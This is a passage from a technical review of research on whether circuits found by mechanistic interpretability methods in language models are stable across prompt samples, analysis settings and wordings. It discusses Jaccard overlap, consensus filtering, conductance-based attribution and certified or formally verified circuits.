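So a typical pair of circuits would differ in more than a quarter of their edges. Méloux and colleagues also repeated the experiment with independently generated datasets instead of bootstrap ones. In the table, circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's. There are no results for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than.

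| Task and model | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, new datasets | Circuit error, bootstrap | Circuit error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
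| SVA, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| SVA, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| SVA, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are less stable in the larger models and that instruction tuning makes little difference. The evidence for the first conclusion is weak. GPT-2 small's perfect score on SVA comes from a circuit with a single edge, which must run directly from the input to the output and so includes no heads or MLP blocks. Without that score, the overall mean falls to 0.50, and only IOI is left for comparing model sizes.

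The other circuits are small too. The search started with the 30 highest-scoring edges and added more only until a path connected the input to the output. In a separate test with ordinary patching, EAP-IG's IOI circuits had 20 edges in GPT-2 small and seven in each Llama model, far fewer than the 325 to 650 that Hanna and colleagues aimed for in GPT-2 small. Swapping four edges in a 20-edge circuit gives a Jaccard index of 16/24, or 0.67, between the old and new circuits. With seven edges, three swaps reduce it to 0.40. Overlap between the Llama circuits on IOI also varied widely across pairs, with a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.33, so some pairs must be nearly identical and others nearly disjoint.

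Many of the Llama circuits also fail to reproduce the full model's behaviour. On SVA, and on the bootstrap datasets for IOI, they disagreed with the model on 66–80% of prompts, which makes changes in their edges hard to interpret. The most informative result is probably GPT-2 small on IOI, where the circuits matched the model on 89% of prompts but still had a mean overlap of only 0.67.

### Why did new datasets give more stable circuits?

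The mean index was 0.790 for new datasets and about the same for paraphrased prompts. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the specific edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in the prompts.

A bootstrap dataset repeats some of the original prompts and omits others, so it contains only about 63% of them. Even so, the averages from two bootstrap datasets differ by about as much as those from two new datasets of the same size, which is why the bootstrap is useful for estimating sampling error. If anything, circuits found on bootstrap datasets should agree slightly more than circuits found on new ones, because the bootstrap datasets are all drawn from the same original prompts.

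Something else must therefore have changed between the two experiments, so 0.790 is not a corrected version of 0.561. The circuit errors also suggest this, since the error for Llama on IOI fell from 0.66 to 0.15, and redrawing prompts from one population shouldn't cause a drop that large. The study used both a ready-made IOI dataset and a program that generates IOI prompts, so the two experiments probably used different kinds of prompts, and perhaps different numbers of them.

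Méloux and colleagues also take the high error on bootstrap datasets as a sign that the circuits generalise poorly to small changes in the data. But they tested each circuit on the same prompts they used to find it, so the error measures how well the circuit fits those prompts, not whether it generalises.

### Two peaks from one borderline edge

In GPT-2 small, the Jaccard indices sometimes clustered around two values instead of one. Méloux and colleagues say the model could have two distinct circuits for the task, with each dataset favouring one or the other, but that a few borderline edges could also be responsible.

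In the invented example, if half the datasets select the circuit through B and half select the one through C, about half of all pairs will have a Jaccard index of 1 and the rest an index of 0.33. The mean is 0.67, but no pair has that value. A single near-tie can therefore produce two clear peaks, even though the scores of B and C hardly differ between datasets. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher would have to check which edges differ between the clusters and how close their scores are to the cut-off.

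### Changing the method instead of the prompts

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and varied the analysis. They tried four versions of EAP, two ways of combining an edge's scores (sum and median) and several replacement values for activations outside the circuit. For each model and task, they compared the results with a median circuit.

Some circuits overlapped very little, as measured by the Jaccard index. For Llama Instruct on Greater-Than, the index was 0.086 after switching from sums to medians and from average activations to corrupted ones. On IOI, it was 0.071 for a simplified method that uses only the clean and corrupted endpoints.

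The circuits were also tiny. An index of 0.086 means that circuits of 10 and 28 edges shared three edges, and with such unequal sizes the index could not have exceeded 0.36. The 0.071 comes from circuits of six and nine edges with one in common. For the lowest value for the base Llama model, 0.016, the seven-edge median circuit lies entirely inside a circuit of 448 edges, so the value is low because the circuits differ so much in size.

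On IOI in Llama Instruct, five circuits with 3 to 12 edges all disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, and their output probabilities were equally far from the model's. All five used corrupted activations outside the circuit, while the two circuits that used averages had different errors. So few edges probably have little effect on the output, and the score mostly reflects the activations outside the circuit. If so, the five circuits' errors match because the circuits are equally ineffective, not because they are different solutions that work equally well.

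The circuit also depends on how the prompts are corrupted. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The circuit changed with the strength of the noise, and the overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2. They argue that each strength tests something different, because the components that carry a small disturbance to the output may not be the ones that carry a large one.

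*Explanation Multiplicity* directly compares the choice of prompts with other choices. It searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, including five random draws of prompts. The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04. The index is low partly because the circuits ranged in size from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit contained in a 10,000-edge one has an index of only 0.001.

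It then converted each circuit into a simple claim about how large it was and whether it lay mostly in early, middle or late layers. In 73.2% of pairs, the two analyses led to different claims. The figure was 73.1% when both used the same draw of prompts and 59.4% when both used the same evaluation score. So the draw of prompts contributed almost nothing to disagreement between analysts who also made different choices of method. Redrawing the prompts could still matter on its own, since analyses that already differ in method and score can hardly disagree more when the prompts change too.

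### A stable core

A circuit can keep a small core of edges while many others change. Méloux and colleagues found 330 Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small while varying several parts of the analysis at once, and counted how often each edge appeared. Of the model's 32,491 edges, only 464 appeared in any circuit, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and four appeared in more than 80%. One of these four ran from head 9 in layer 9 to the output, and the other three connected MLP blocks to each other or to the output.

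*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looked for a core using larger circuits that reproduce the behaviour well. The task is to copy a word. The prompt contains five words and a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the same five words again, and the model should produce the target. The study used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and five conditions that differed in how common the words were in the training data. The researchers drew three new sets of prompts for each condition. They found the circuits with ACDC, which goes through the edges in turn and removes any whose exact patching changes the output by less than a set threshold.

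Circuits from different prompt draws of the same condition had a mean Jaccard index of 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest. Each circuit had 400 to 3,600 edges, so a few swapped edges can't explain these differences, and neither can gradient approximation. The larger models used fewer prompts for discovery, as few as 64 instead of 256, so model size may not be the only reason for the decline.

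Some edges were much more stable than others. Of the edges that appeared in all five conditions, 57–82% recurred in all three draws, depending on the model, compared with about 1% of the edges that appeared in only one condition. But on their own, the edges common to all five conditions kept only 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. In the four larger models, adding the edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit's accuracy.

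### Do different circuits do the same job?

The circuits in that study also worked about equally well on other draws of prompts, where they were 0.990 to 1.017 times as accurate as on their own draw. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes that ACDC picks from a family of interchangeable circuits.

*Explanation Multiplicity* disputes this for IOI. Pairs of its circuits were both right or both wrong on a prompt 60% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. Many of the smaller circuits were right about half the time, so they may have been performing at chance. But chance performance can't explain why kappa stayed below 0.05 even for circuit sizes with 95% accuracy.

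*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports higher agreement, 78–93% in the four larger models, but its circuits also had average accuracies of 88–96%. Two circuits that are each right on 88% of prompts would agree on 79% of them even if their mistakes were unrelated ($0.88^2 + 0.12^2$), and at 96% accuracy they would agree on 92%. The reported agreement is therefore about what chance would produce. The paper does show that the circuits perform equally well on average, but they may fail on different prompts, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that they carry out the same computation on each prompt.

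### Noise, or no single answer?

Circuits found on different samples can differ because the samples are too small. This finite-sample noise shrinks as the researcher adds prompts. A second problem is non-identifiability, where several circuits satisfy the criteria for a good explanation equally well, so even unlimited data would not single out one of them.

Bootstrap results directly measure only how much a circuit varies with the sample of prompts, not whether other circuits are equally faithful. With unlimited prompts, one scoring method and one cut-off would return the same circuit every time (unless two scores were exactly tied), even if many other circuits were just as faithful. A Jaccard index of 1 therefore doesn't show that a circuit is unique, nor does a low index show that there are several good ones. Méloux and colleagues draw the same distinction and say that their results are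 consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it. In practice, the two problems are probably connected, because edges that can replace each other may well have similar scores, and noise most easily changes which edges are selected when their scores are close.

A researcher could separate noise from non-identifiability by repeating the bootstrap with 100, 400 and 1,600 independent prompts. Each step halves the standard error, so if noise is to blame, the overlap should rise towards 1. Part of the noise may also come from the gradient approximation. When Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, a modified estimator gave overlaps at least as high as EAP-IG's. To test for non-identifiability, the researcher would have to look for other circuits that meet the same standard.

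Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested every possible circuit in networks small enough to list them all. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Many different circuits reproduced its output without error, and a given circuit had several valid interpretations of what its neurons computed. They used every possible input, so there was no sampling noise.

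Something similar happens in pretrained language models. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used questions that need two steps, such as one about *The Lion King* that leads through Simba to the answer "Scar". Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer is the intermediate step, "Simba". This usually made the model prefer the simpler question's answer to the original one. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

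When the full group of neurons changed the model's preference on a question, two subsets with no neurons in common could sometimes each change it alone. This happened for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. Each test used a single question, so redrawing prompts did not cause this result. However, changing an answer is an easier standard to meet than reproducing a behaviour, and it is easiest when the model is unsure. Separate subsets existed for 13 of 15 questions where the model preferred the right answer by less than 4 logits, but only 4 of 13 where the margin was larger. Yavuz chose the 4-logit threshold after seeing some of the results.

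Non-identifiability matters when the goal is to explain how the model performs IOI, because two incompatible explanations may pass every test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points out that someone who only wants to predict or control the model can accept any circuit that works for that purpose.

### Is 0.8 a sensible bar?

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the mean pairwise Jaccard index from at least 100 bootstrap datasets, and suggest that a circuit should score above 0.8 to count as stable. They stress that this threshold is tentative. In their bootstrap results, only the one-edge circuit would pass.

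The threshold is much stricter for small circuits. Two circuits of equal size must share about 89% of their edges to meet it. Two 500-edge circuits can therefore differ by 55 swapped edges and still pass, but a single swap between two seven-edge circuits lowers the index to 0.75, which is too low.

The index also needs a baseline. Two random 20-edge circuits in GPT-2 small would have an expected index of about 0.0003, so almost any overlap is above chance. But *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports an index of 0.78–0.80 for repeated extractions from the same model with the same prompts, and at its sparse checkpoints, random selections of the same size from each circuit's own list of candidates already reached 0.75–0.77. Short lists would make high overlap hard to avoid. With a baseline that high, an index above 0.8 would be very weak evidence that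 the same circuit had come back.

The index counts every edge equally, so losing the strongest edge lowers it no more than losing the weakest. Méloux and colleagues note that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core. A simple alternative, already available from the bootstrap, is the share of the 100 circuits that contain each edge. Readers could use it to check whether the edges named in the explanation are among the stable ones.

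Méloux and colleagues also recommend reporting the CV of the circuit error, but the error itself is more important. Llama's circuits for subject–verb agreement had a CV of just 0.04 because they disagreed with the full model on about 80% of prompts every time.

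## Can circuit discovery be made more stable?

The simplest remedy is to use more examples. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of vision transformers, found that repeated runs agreed more closely as the number of images grew, and that edges leaving attention heads were the least stable. In language models, ordinary circuit discovery can already be quite repeatable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* repeated its search on three sets of prompts in four models, and the circuits overlapped with Jaccard indices of 0.8 to 1.0. But when two edges have nearly equal scores, telling them apart could take tens of thousands of prompts, so it is often more practical to leave out components whose place in the circuit is uncertain.

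### Keeping only what recurs

Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, studied ESM-3 and ESM-C, two protein language models that work much like text models but use amino acids instead of words. The models had to fill in a missing amino acid in a segment that occurs twice in the same protein, with small differences. For each of five random seeds, the researchers drew a new sample of proteins, ranked attention heads and MLP blocks with integrated gradients, and kept just enough of them to reach 85% faithfulness. They also ranked the neurons inside the selected MLP blocks. They then analyzed only the components found in at least four of the five circuits.

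| | ESM-3, in any circuit | ESM-3, in four or more | ESM-C, in any circuit | ESM-C, in four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 180 | 149 (83%) | 124 | 102 (82%) |
| MLP blocks | 47 | 45 (96%) | 35 | 32 (91%) |
| Neurons | 9,461 | 3,394 (36%) | 19,233 | 3,510 (18%) |

The agreement on heads is far above chance. ESM-3 has 1,152 heads, and its circuits contain 158 of them on average. If each run had picked that many at random, only about two heads would have passed the filter. Neurons were much less consistent, which Pomerants and colleagues attribute partly to neurons that matter only for particular proteins.

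The filter hardly changed which heads and blocks were selected, since those that passed had an overlap of about 99% with those ranked highest by importance. For heads, then, the five runs were mainly useful for showing that the ranking could be trusted. The filter changed the selection of neurons more, with an overlap of 84% in ESM-3 and 80% in ESM-C.

A consensus filter can also remove something the model needs. Suppose heads B and C do the same job and have nearly equal scores, so that each run picks one of them at random. The chance that B appears in at least four of five circuits is 6/32, or 19%, and the same goes for C. In the remaining 62% of cases, the filter drops both, and the consensus circuit has no head for that job.

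Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, filtered edges by the sign of their scores instead. Across ten samples of IOI prompts, 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small had a positive EAP-IG score on some samples and a negative one on others. They therefore computed each edge's score on ten bootstrap datasets and kept the edge only if the interval

$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{10}}$$

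lay entirely on one side of a threshold, where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ten scores.

The spread between bootstrap averages already estimates the standard error, so dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$ makes this interval about three times too narrow. With a threshold of zero, more than half of the edges with no true effect would pass the filter, and adding more bootstrap datasets would let even more through.

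The filter had a mixed effect on circuit quality. Nikankin and colleagues used two scores, both based on a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The first, the area under the curve, is higher when circuits favour the right answer more strongly, even if they favour it more than the full model does. The filter improved this score in all six combinations of model and task. The second, the gap between the curve and 1, measures how well the circuits match the model, so it matters more to a researcher who wants to explain the model. It got worse in four of the six combinations, rising from 0.025 to 0.285 for Qwen-2.5 on IOI.

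Consensus can also deal with arbitrary cut-offs. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) built a graph of the important features and connections for a single prompt, pruned it with nine pairs of thresholds, and kept the edges that survived all nine. On Gemma 2 2B, the pruned graphs had an average pairwise Jaccard index of only 0.33. Patching the nodes of the consensus circuit moved the output 57% as far as patching every node that survived at least one pair of thresholds, compared with 20% for an equal number of random nodes. But each graph describes one prompt, so an edge that survives every threshold may still be absent from another prompt's graph.

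Some uses of a circuit don't depend on exactly which edges it contains. *CircuitSteer* (2026) combines the features in a circuit into steering vectors, which it adds to a model's activations to make the model less toxic or sycophantic. Circuits found on two different samples of examples had Jaccard indices of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy, but their steering vectors were nearly the same, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97.

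### Conductance-based EAP

Filtering doesn't change the scores. Wu and colleagues tried to improve them with conductance-based EAP (CEAP), a modification of EAP-IG that takes about as much computation.

CEAP follows the same path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one as EAP-IG, in $K$ equal steps. Let $a^k$ be one of the numbers that an edge carries after $k$ steps, and let $g^k$ be the gradient of the task score with respect to $a$ at that point. The two scores are

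$$\text{EAP-IG} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,\frac{a^K - a^0}{K}, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big).$$

An edge's score is the sum over all the numbers it carries. EAP-IG treats $a$ as if it changed by the same amount at every step. The input changes evenly, but earlier layers can make $a$ change a lot at one step and barely at the next. CEAP multiplies each gradient by the actual change in $a$ at that step.

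This can reverse a ranking. In an example adapted from Wu and colleagues, the output is the sum of two branches, A and B, and the input moves in three steps.

| Branch | Change in signal at each step | Gradient at each step | Effect of patching | CEAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 × 2/3 = 3.33 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 |

Most of A's change happens during the second step, when A has no influence on the output. EAP-IG spreads A's change evenly over the three steps, so it overestimates A's effect. If the circuit can include only one branch, EAP-IG keeps A, although patching B has the larger effect.

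Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks branches correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches, a property they call additive order preservation. In a transformer, later layers combine the signals in more complicated ways, so the proof doesn't guarantee a correct ranking there. The proof also doesn't show that CEAP's rankings are more stable, since a less accurate method can be just as stable if it makes the same mistake on every sample. Experiments are needed to test whether CEAP gives more repeatable circuits.

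Of the modified estimators, CEAP was the one whose circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's across four samples of 1,000 prompts. Wu and colleagues compared the two methods in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B on subject–verb agreement, IOI and Greater-Than, searching for circuits separately within each template. They plot the results against circuit size and give no average gain, so it is hard to say how much of the instability CEAP removes.

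The circuits were not consistently more faithful. In GPT-2 XL, small CEAP circuits did better on nearly all the agreement templates, but the results for IOI and Greater-Than were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Both methods score edges while the whole network moves from one prompt to the other, but a faithfulness test holds the excluded edges at their corrupted values, which changes the path the other activations take.

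### Certified Circuits

Neither consensus nor CEAP guarantees anything about a dataset that the researcher hasn't tried. *Certified Circuits* does, for datasets that differ from the original by a limited number of edits. An edit adds, removes or replaces one example. The procedure works with any discovery method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset independently with probability $p$, and run the discovery method on the rest.
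2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component is in the circuit.
3. Include a component if its true inclusion rate is above a threshold $\tau$, exclude it if its exclusion rate is above $\tau$, and abstain otherwise. A statistical test, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of components, allows for the limited number of runs.
4. Build the circuit from the included components alone.

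The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose someone edits $r$ examples. With probability $p^r$, the random deletion removes all the edited examples, and the discovery method then sees exactly what it would have seen without the edits. So the edits can change a component's inclusion rate by at most $1 - p^r$. A rate above $\tau$ must stay above one half as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge 0.5$, which gives

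$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the certificate covers one edit. With $p = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.9$, it covers nine.

According to the theorem in *Certified Circuits*, a component's status stays the same after the edits, but the proof shows only that the majority vote on including it stays the same. For example, if a component has an inclusion rate of 91% and the threshold is 90%, nine edits at $p = 0.95$ could in principle lower the rate to 54%. Most runs would still include the component, but the procedure would abstain, and it would drop out of the circuit.

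Most of the experiments used image classifiers, but the study also tested a language model, GPT-2 small. For that test, it used EAP-IG to find circuits, with 100 prompts for each of three tasks: IOI, a harder version with longer prompts, and a variant of Greater-Than. On new prompts of the same kind, both the ordinary and the certified circuits reached 100% accuracy, and the certified ones had fewer edges.

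| Task | Edits certified | Edges, EAP-IG | Edges, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 9 | 30% | 12.9% |
| IOI-Hard | 42 | 20% | 12.5% |
| Greater-Than | 50 | 4% | 1.0% |

The comparison somewhat favours the certified circuits, because the study tried nine combinations of $p$ and $\tau$ and reported the best one for each test set. The IOI circuit still has about 4,200 edges, far too many to interpret one by one.

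The gains on images were larger but harder to interpret. On ImageNet photographs, certified circuits in the classifier ResNet-101 labelled 95% correctly, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full model. On a set of photographs chosen because classifiers tend to get them wrong, the figures were 94%, 60% and 7%. But the study tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that gave every image the same label could have scored 100%. The certified circuits are also not a faithful account of the model, because they were right far more often than it was on the second set.

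Voting and abstaining on split votes both contributed to these gains. On images, circuits that included every component with more than half the votes did better than ordinary circuits but clearly worse than certified ones. The procedure also takes little compute if the researcher saves the scores for each image. On ResNet-101, all 1,000 runs together took 2.4 times as long as one ordinary run.

The high numbers of certified edits for language rely on very small subsets of prompts. IOI-Hard and Greater-Than used $p = 0.99$, which means each prompt is dropped with 99% probability, so a random subset drawn from 100 prompts contains one prompt on average. The procedure therefore tends to select edges that recur in the circuits for nearly all single prompts. More than a third of the subsets would contain no prompts ($0.99^{100} = 0.37$), so the outcome also depends on how the code handles an empty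 dataset.

None of the certificates would cover a completely new sample of 100 prompts, which takes 100 edits. A bootstrap redraw of 100 prompts takes about 37 edits, one for each prompt it leaves out. The certificates for IOI-Hard and Greater-Than would cover most such redraws, but the one for IOI would not. The study also reports a mean overlap of 0.973 between certified ImageNet circuits from 40 random seeds, but those runs used the same images with different random deletions, so they don't show what would happen with new images.

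### Circuits with a formal proof

Circuit discovery can find the same circuit on every dataset, and that circuit can still fail to match the model on inputs between the tested ones. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) addresses this with neural network verification, which uses mathematical bounds to prove that a network's output stays within set limits for every input in a continuous region.

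One method places a copy of the circuit next to the full model and feeds both the same input. A verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a chosen tolerance for every input in a region, such as all images whose pixels differ only slightly from those of a given image. A second version of the proof keeps the circuit's input fixed and lets the activations outside the circuit take any values that inputs in the region could produce, so the result doesn't depend on one particular set of patched values.

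To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues started with the full model and went through its components in turn, removing one only if the verifier could prove that the remaining circuit still matched the model. They compared this with the same search using ordinary tests on sampled inputs. The table's robust share is the percentage of circuits from the ordinary search that stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. The corresponding figure for the verified search is 100% by design.

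| Image dataset | Robust share, ordinary search | Components, ordinary | Components, verified | Time, ordinary | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The verified circuits are only slightly larger, so most of the ordinary ones were missing just a few components. But the verified search took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long, even though the models were small image models and the components were whole neurons or filters rather than edges. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

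Language models pose a further difficulty because most points near a word's embedding don't correspond to any word, whereas an image with slightly different pixels is still an image. We could therefore learn little from a proof that covers a small region around one prompt about the same prompt with another name, let alone about another sentence.

### What a stable circuit can still get wrong

Any claim that a method is stable needs a check that its circuits are faithful, because overlap measures only how consistent the method's output is. A method that ignored the data and always returned the same arbitrary edges would have a Jaccard index of 1, and *Certified Circuits* could certify it against any number of edits. Wu and colleagues raise this possibility for their own comparison and check that CEAP circuits have low unfaithfulness.

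Formal proof doesn't remove non-identifiability either. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy model in which one component alone reproduces the output exactly for every possible input, and so does a pair of other components. A search for the smallest circuit would always return the single component and miss the pair.

Making a circuit more stable can also make it less complete. Consensus filters and *Certified Circuits* will both leave out a component that matters a great deal on 5% of prompts and not at all on the rest, because it will lose most votes. The circuit may then fail on those prompts while its average score hardly changes. Reporting the abstentions along with the circuit would at least show readers which components might matter in some cases.

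A certificate for nine edits holds however the nine replacement prompts are worded. But it covers only which edges win the vote, not whether the circuit works on the replacements, and rewording all 100 prompts would take 100 edits. *Certified Circuits* therefore tested new wordings separately, by adding distracting clauses to the prompts. The certified IOI-Hard circuit was right on 91% of these prompts and the ordinary one on 85%. On plain IOI, however, the certified circuit needed 49% of the model's edges to reach its best accuracy on the altered prompts, up from 13% with the original wording.

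## Do differently worded prompts for one task use the same circuit?

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as following a simple rule: find the names in the sentence, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. The rule depends only on the names, so it should work for almost any wording. But it leaves no name to output when both occur twice, as in "John and Mary went to the store. Mary was happy ...". Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small usually still gets such prompts right, though by a smaller margin.

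Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) used these prompts in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* to test how well the circuit generalizes. They called the prompts DoubleIO and made another variant, TripleIO, by also inserting "Mary sat on a bench." They then compared the full model with the original 26-head circuit on 200 prompts of each kind.

| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
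|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

On the new prompts, the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, although it would fail on them if it followed the rule.

This happens because researchers test a circuit by replacing the signals on every path outside it with averages. In the original prompts, only the wrong name repeats, so the circuit's duplicate-token heads take their input only from the second "John". Any signals from the second "Mary" travel outside the circuit and are replaced, so the circuit never receives the information that Mary's name repeats too. It suppresses John and outputs Mary, which happens to be right.

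Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, because S2 is their label for the second mention of the sentence's subject, John. It is a side effect of the test and does not occur in the full model. For example, head 6 in layer 8, one of the S-inhibition heads, attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but inside the circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as much. A circuit can thus score very well on a new wording for a reason unrelated to how the model handles that wording, and only comparing the circuit with the full model reveals this.

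They then used path patching again to search for a new circuit for each kind of prompt. They found the same 26 heads in the same roles. The DoubleIO circuit needed ten extra edges, which carry signals from the second "Mary" to the duplicate-token heads and to the previous-token heads that work with them, and the TripleIO circuit needed twenty. The original 110 edges therefore make up 92% of the DoubleIO circuit and 85% of the TripleIO circuit. The extra edges make the circuits worse at the task but closer to the model, with a faithfulness of 0.77 for DoubleIO and 0.79 for TripleIO.

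This is good evidence that the model reuses the same heads on the new versions. It is weaker evidence about wording in general, because both versions keep the original sentence and only insert others. The new circuits also leave more than a fifth of the logit difference unexplained, and an average over 200 prompts can't show whether the model uses a different circuit on some of them. Nainani and colleagues did find one sign that it does. The model does better on DoubleIO when the right name comes first, and head 2 in layer 2 attends mostly to whichever name came first.

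### Tracing one prompt at a time

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt. Its method, ACC++, needs neither patching nor a corrupted prompt. It starts with the components that directly affect the answer. If any of these is an attention head that attends strongly from one token to another, ACC++ identifies which earlier components caused this. It subtracts their contributions from the head's input mathematically, largest first, until the calculated attention falls below a threshold. It then repeats this for any heads among those earlier components, working back to the start of the model.

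ACC++ also records the direction of each contribution. A head can respond to many features, and the direction identifies which one the contribution carries. Franco and colleagues call this direction a signal. Two prompts can therefore share heads, and even edges, but differ in the signals that pass between those heads.

They traced up to 3,000 IOI prompts per model, covering 15 wordings with both orders of the names, and clustered the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits grouped by name order. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by surface wording, so "were working at the" and "were commuting to the" fell into separate clusters. In Gemma-2 2B, neither name order nor wording separated the circuits cleanly.

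The clusters are closer together than this may suggest. Franco and colleagues report the average Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index) between circuits that share a wording or a name order, relative to the average for all pairs. If every group has about the same number of prompts, those figures imply the following differences.

| Model | How much closer circuits are with the same name order than with opposite orders | How much closer they are with the same wording than with different wordings |
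|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6% | 7% |
| Pythia-160M | 3% | 12% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 2% | 3% |

So most of the variation is between prompts that share a wording or a name order. In GPT-2 small, wording matters about as much as order by this measure. Order may stand out in the cluster plot because it splits the prompts into two halves, while wording splits them into 15 small groups. Small but consistent differences can still produce clean clusters. If each circuit has many edges that appear only for its own prompt, every pair of circuits will differ a lot, but a few edges that always follow the name order are enough to sort the circuits into two groups.

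How sharp the clusters are also depends on which parts of the circuits are compared. Franco and colleagues found the blurriest clusters when they compared only the heads and MLP blocks in each circuit, sharper ones when they compared edges, and the sharpest when they compared signals. This fits Nainani and colleagues' finding that the heads stay the same while some connections change. It also resembles Li and Subramani's result that heads recur from prompt to prompt while neurons mostly don't.

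For example, head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, appears in the GPT-2 small circuits for both name orders, but the signals it receives differ so much that their cosine similarity is negative. Franco and colleagues had a language model label the signals from passages that activate them. When the right name comes second, four heads mark it as something like "second item in parallel pair", and head 9 in layer 9 reads that mark. When the right name comes first, that mark can't identify it, so the head uses more general signals about matching positions in a repeated structure.

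This account of two different mechanisms is plausible, but it compares only one representative prompt from each group. The two prompts also differ in wording ("While Justin and Daniel were working at the house" and "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden"), so name order may not explain all of the difference. The labels are also rough. In a statistical test, they fitted better than chance for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% of those in Gemma-2 2B.

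In Pythia-160M, the circuits for "working at" and "commuting to" belong to separate clusters, yet most of their signals match almost one to one once the names and objects are exchanged. Franco and colleagues conclude that the two circuits largely reuse the same mechanism. Other pairs of wordings had much weaker matches. Separate clusters are therefore a reason to look for separate mechanisms, but they don't prove that those mechanisms exist.

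### Subject–verb agreement and sparse models

Wu and colleagues found a much starker split between templates. They took 1,000 prompts that used different templates for the same task, scored every edge with CEAP and built a circuit for each prompt. The circuits were just large enough to bring average unfaithfulness below 0.2. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompts fell into two groups of templates. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. They also found template-dependent circuits for IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M.

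Their agreement templates differ in grammar as well as wording. "The teachers the parent" begins a clause inside another clause, while "The senators like to watch television shows and" needs a second verb for the same subject. A model might well handle these differently even if a linguist would call both agreement. The case for separate mechanisms is strongest where a circuit also fails when applied to another template. For example, the circuit for the sentence about senators reversed the model's preference on the sentence about teachers.

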